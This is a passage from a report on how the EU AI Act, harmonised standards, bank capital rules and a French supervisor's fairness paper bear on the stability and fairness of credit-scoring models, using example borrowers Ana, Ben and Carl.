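Even if the individual reading is correct, a conflict ratio is only a partial measure of accuracy. Whatever the true outcome, either the models in the minority or those in the majority are wrong about a person, so

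share of models wrong about a person ≥ conflict ratio

In the retraining example, exactly half of the ten models are wrong about Ben, and at least three are wrong about Ana. A high ratio therefore shows that the models are unreliable for a person, but a low ratio doesn't show that they are accurate.

The group reading seems to be the better account of what the Act requires. Frohnapfel and colleagues present conflict ratios as one possible way to comply. They concede that the Act gives no criteria for choosing the individuals, and that their advice to deployers goes beyond current duties. A provider could satisfy both readings by reporting each group's error rate and the share of its members whose conflict ratio exceeds 0.2 in a retraining experiment.

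### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit and hiring. For AI covered by existing product laws, such as those on medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, so some hospital models have longer to comply. The European Parliament and Council cited the late arrival of standards and national authorities as reasons for the delay.

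The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, still shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

Systems on the market before the relevant date get a grace period until the provider significantly changes their design. The amendment's explanatory text leaves open whether retraining the same kind of model on new loans counts as such a change. If it doesn't, a lender could launch a model in November 2027, retrain it every quarter, and change the decision about Ana each time without having to comply with Article 15. If it does, the lender has a reason to avoid updates, which would keep Ana's prediction stable but leave the model outdated.

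The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring systems after their release, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The template could usefully include fields for churn at each update and the number of negative flips among people whose outcomes are known.

### The state of the standards

Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general duties into technical requirements. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the standards at the Commission's request.

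Standards work on attacks is further along than standards work on robustness. The *Artificial intelligence* (2026) entry from DIN, the German standards body, shows that the draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was published on 15 May 2026, with a public enquiry open until 15 July. According to DIN's summary, the project covers adversarial examples and data poisoning, and will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a protective measure achieves its goal. For a lender, such criteria could determine which attacks to run and how much success an attacker may have.

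Work on a robustness standard has gone more slowly. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from 2025 lists a combined project on accuracy and robustness that began that May. Comments on it closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS, the Serbian standards body. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, listed parts of the same framework on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on accuracy or robustness. On 4 August 2026, accuracy and robustness became separate projects, EN 18229-4 and EN 18229-5, and DIN lists no draft for either.

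The cybersecurity standard took about 18 months to go from project start to public enquiry. At the same pace, the robustness draft would reach that stage in February 2028, two months after the duties for credit and hiring begin. It may move faster if it can reuse work from the combined project. Until a harmonised robustness standard exists, providers will have to justify their own tests. They can use ISO/IEC 24029, the international series on the robustness of neural networks, as a guide.

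On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that the EU's Official Journal had published the reference to another standard, EN 18286, on quality management. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on Ingenieros.es, calls it the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI. The standard concerns how a provider organises its work, so it is unlikely to settle how often Ana's prediction may change.

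On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters for stability because the people who write EN 18229-5 must decide what "robust" applies to. If they define it only by overall performance, as Tamponi and colleagues do, a provider could comply without measuring churn. If they include individual predictions, retraining tests could become a normal part of compliance.

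### Bank rules on risk grades

Banks already face a rule that comes closer to requiring stability across similar people. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation determines how much capital a bank must hold against its loans. Banks that use their own risk estimates for this purpose sort borrowers into grades. Article 171 requires their grading criteria to be detailed enough for staff to consistently assign borrowers with similar risk to the same grade.

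The rule compares people by risk, so two borrowers with very different jobs and debts can count as similar. Cut-offs can also put borrowers with similar scores in different grades, as would happen to Ana and Ben if one grade began at a score of 0.80. Using more grades reduces the difference between neighbouring grades but creates more boundaries. The rule makes more sense as a requirement to apply the same criteria in the same way to everyone.

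A bank could produce evidence for this by giving the same files to different teams, without showing them each other's results, and counting how often the grades differ. It could do the same with two retrained versions of a model. The second test goes further than Article 171, which concerns grading criteria and doesn't mention retraining, but it would show whether a borrower's grade depends on a random seed.

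Article 174, which Chhun and colleagues quote, requires statistical models used in grading to have good predictive power and no material biases, and their training data to represent the bank's actual borrowers. A bank can measure predictive power with the AUC on later loans, and look for bias by comparing predicted and actual default rates. It can apply the population stability index to the model's inputs to check whether today's borrowers still resemble those in the training data.

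Bank capital rules exist to keep banks solvent. Chhun and colleagues observe that these rules address statistical bias but not discrimination. If a new model swaps the grades of two borrowers with equal loans, the bank's total capital requirement can stay the same, even if one borrower now pays more interest.

Separate consumer credit rules protect borrowers by requiring lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information, particularly on income, spending and financial situation, and by forbidding them to use information from social networks. A lender can check accuracy by comparing the entries with payslips and bank records, and can show relevance by documenting why each entry bears on repayment. The payroll check that exposes Carl's false income would also serve as evidence of compliance.

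According to Chhun and colleagues, consumer credit law treats an unaffordable loan as the main danger, while the AI Act gives more weight to wrongful exclusion. Refusing Carl may protect him from debt, but the danger for Ben is being wrongly excluded. A test that counts every refusal as safe would address unaffordable lending but miss wrongful exclusion.

### The French supervisor on individual fairness

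Chhun and colleagues work for the ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers. The ACPR held workshops with volunteer firms in 2025 and found that the firms wanted clearer guidance on fairness. The July 2026 paper is a basis for consultation and doesn't express the ACPR's official position.

Chhun and colleagues find individual fairness appealing in theory, but they prioritize group fairness because they consider the conditions for using individual fairness in practice particularly demanding. The dispute over similarity metrics described in the theory section supports that judgement.

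But group fairness also requires a contested choice. The paper describes three families of measures, which compare groups by their outcomes, by their error rates, or by how reliable the decisions about them are. When groups differ in their actual risk, no model can satisfy all three at once. Chhun and colleagues say a bank should choose a measure and state the trade-off explicitly. A bank could do the same with a similarity metric, which Dwork and colleagues already wanted published.

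Searches for discriminatory pairs and tests of stability across rebuilds or over time do not need a general similarity metric. A supervisor could ask for these tests now, alongside group measures, and postpone the harder comparison between Ana and Ben until someone proposes a metric that banks and their customers can accept.
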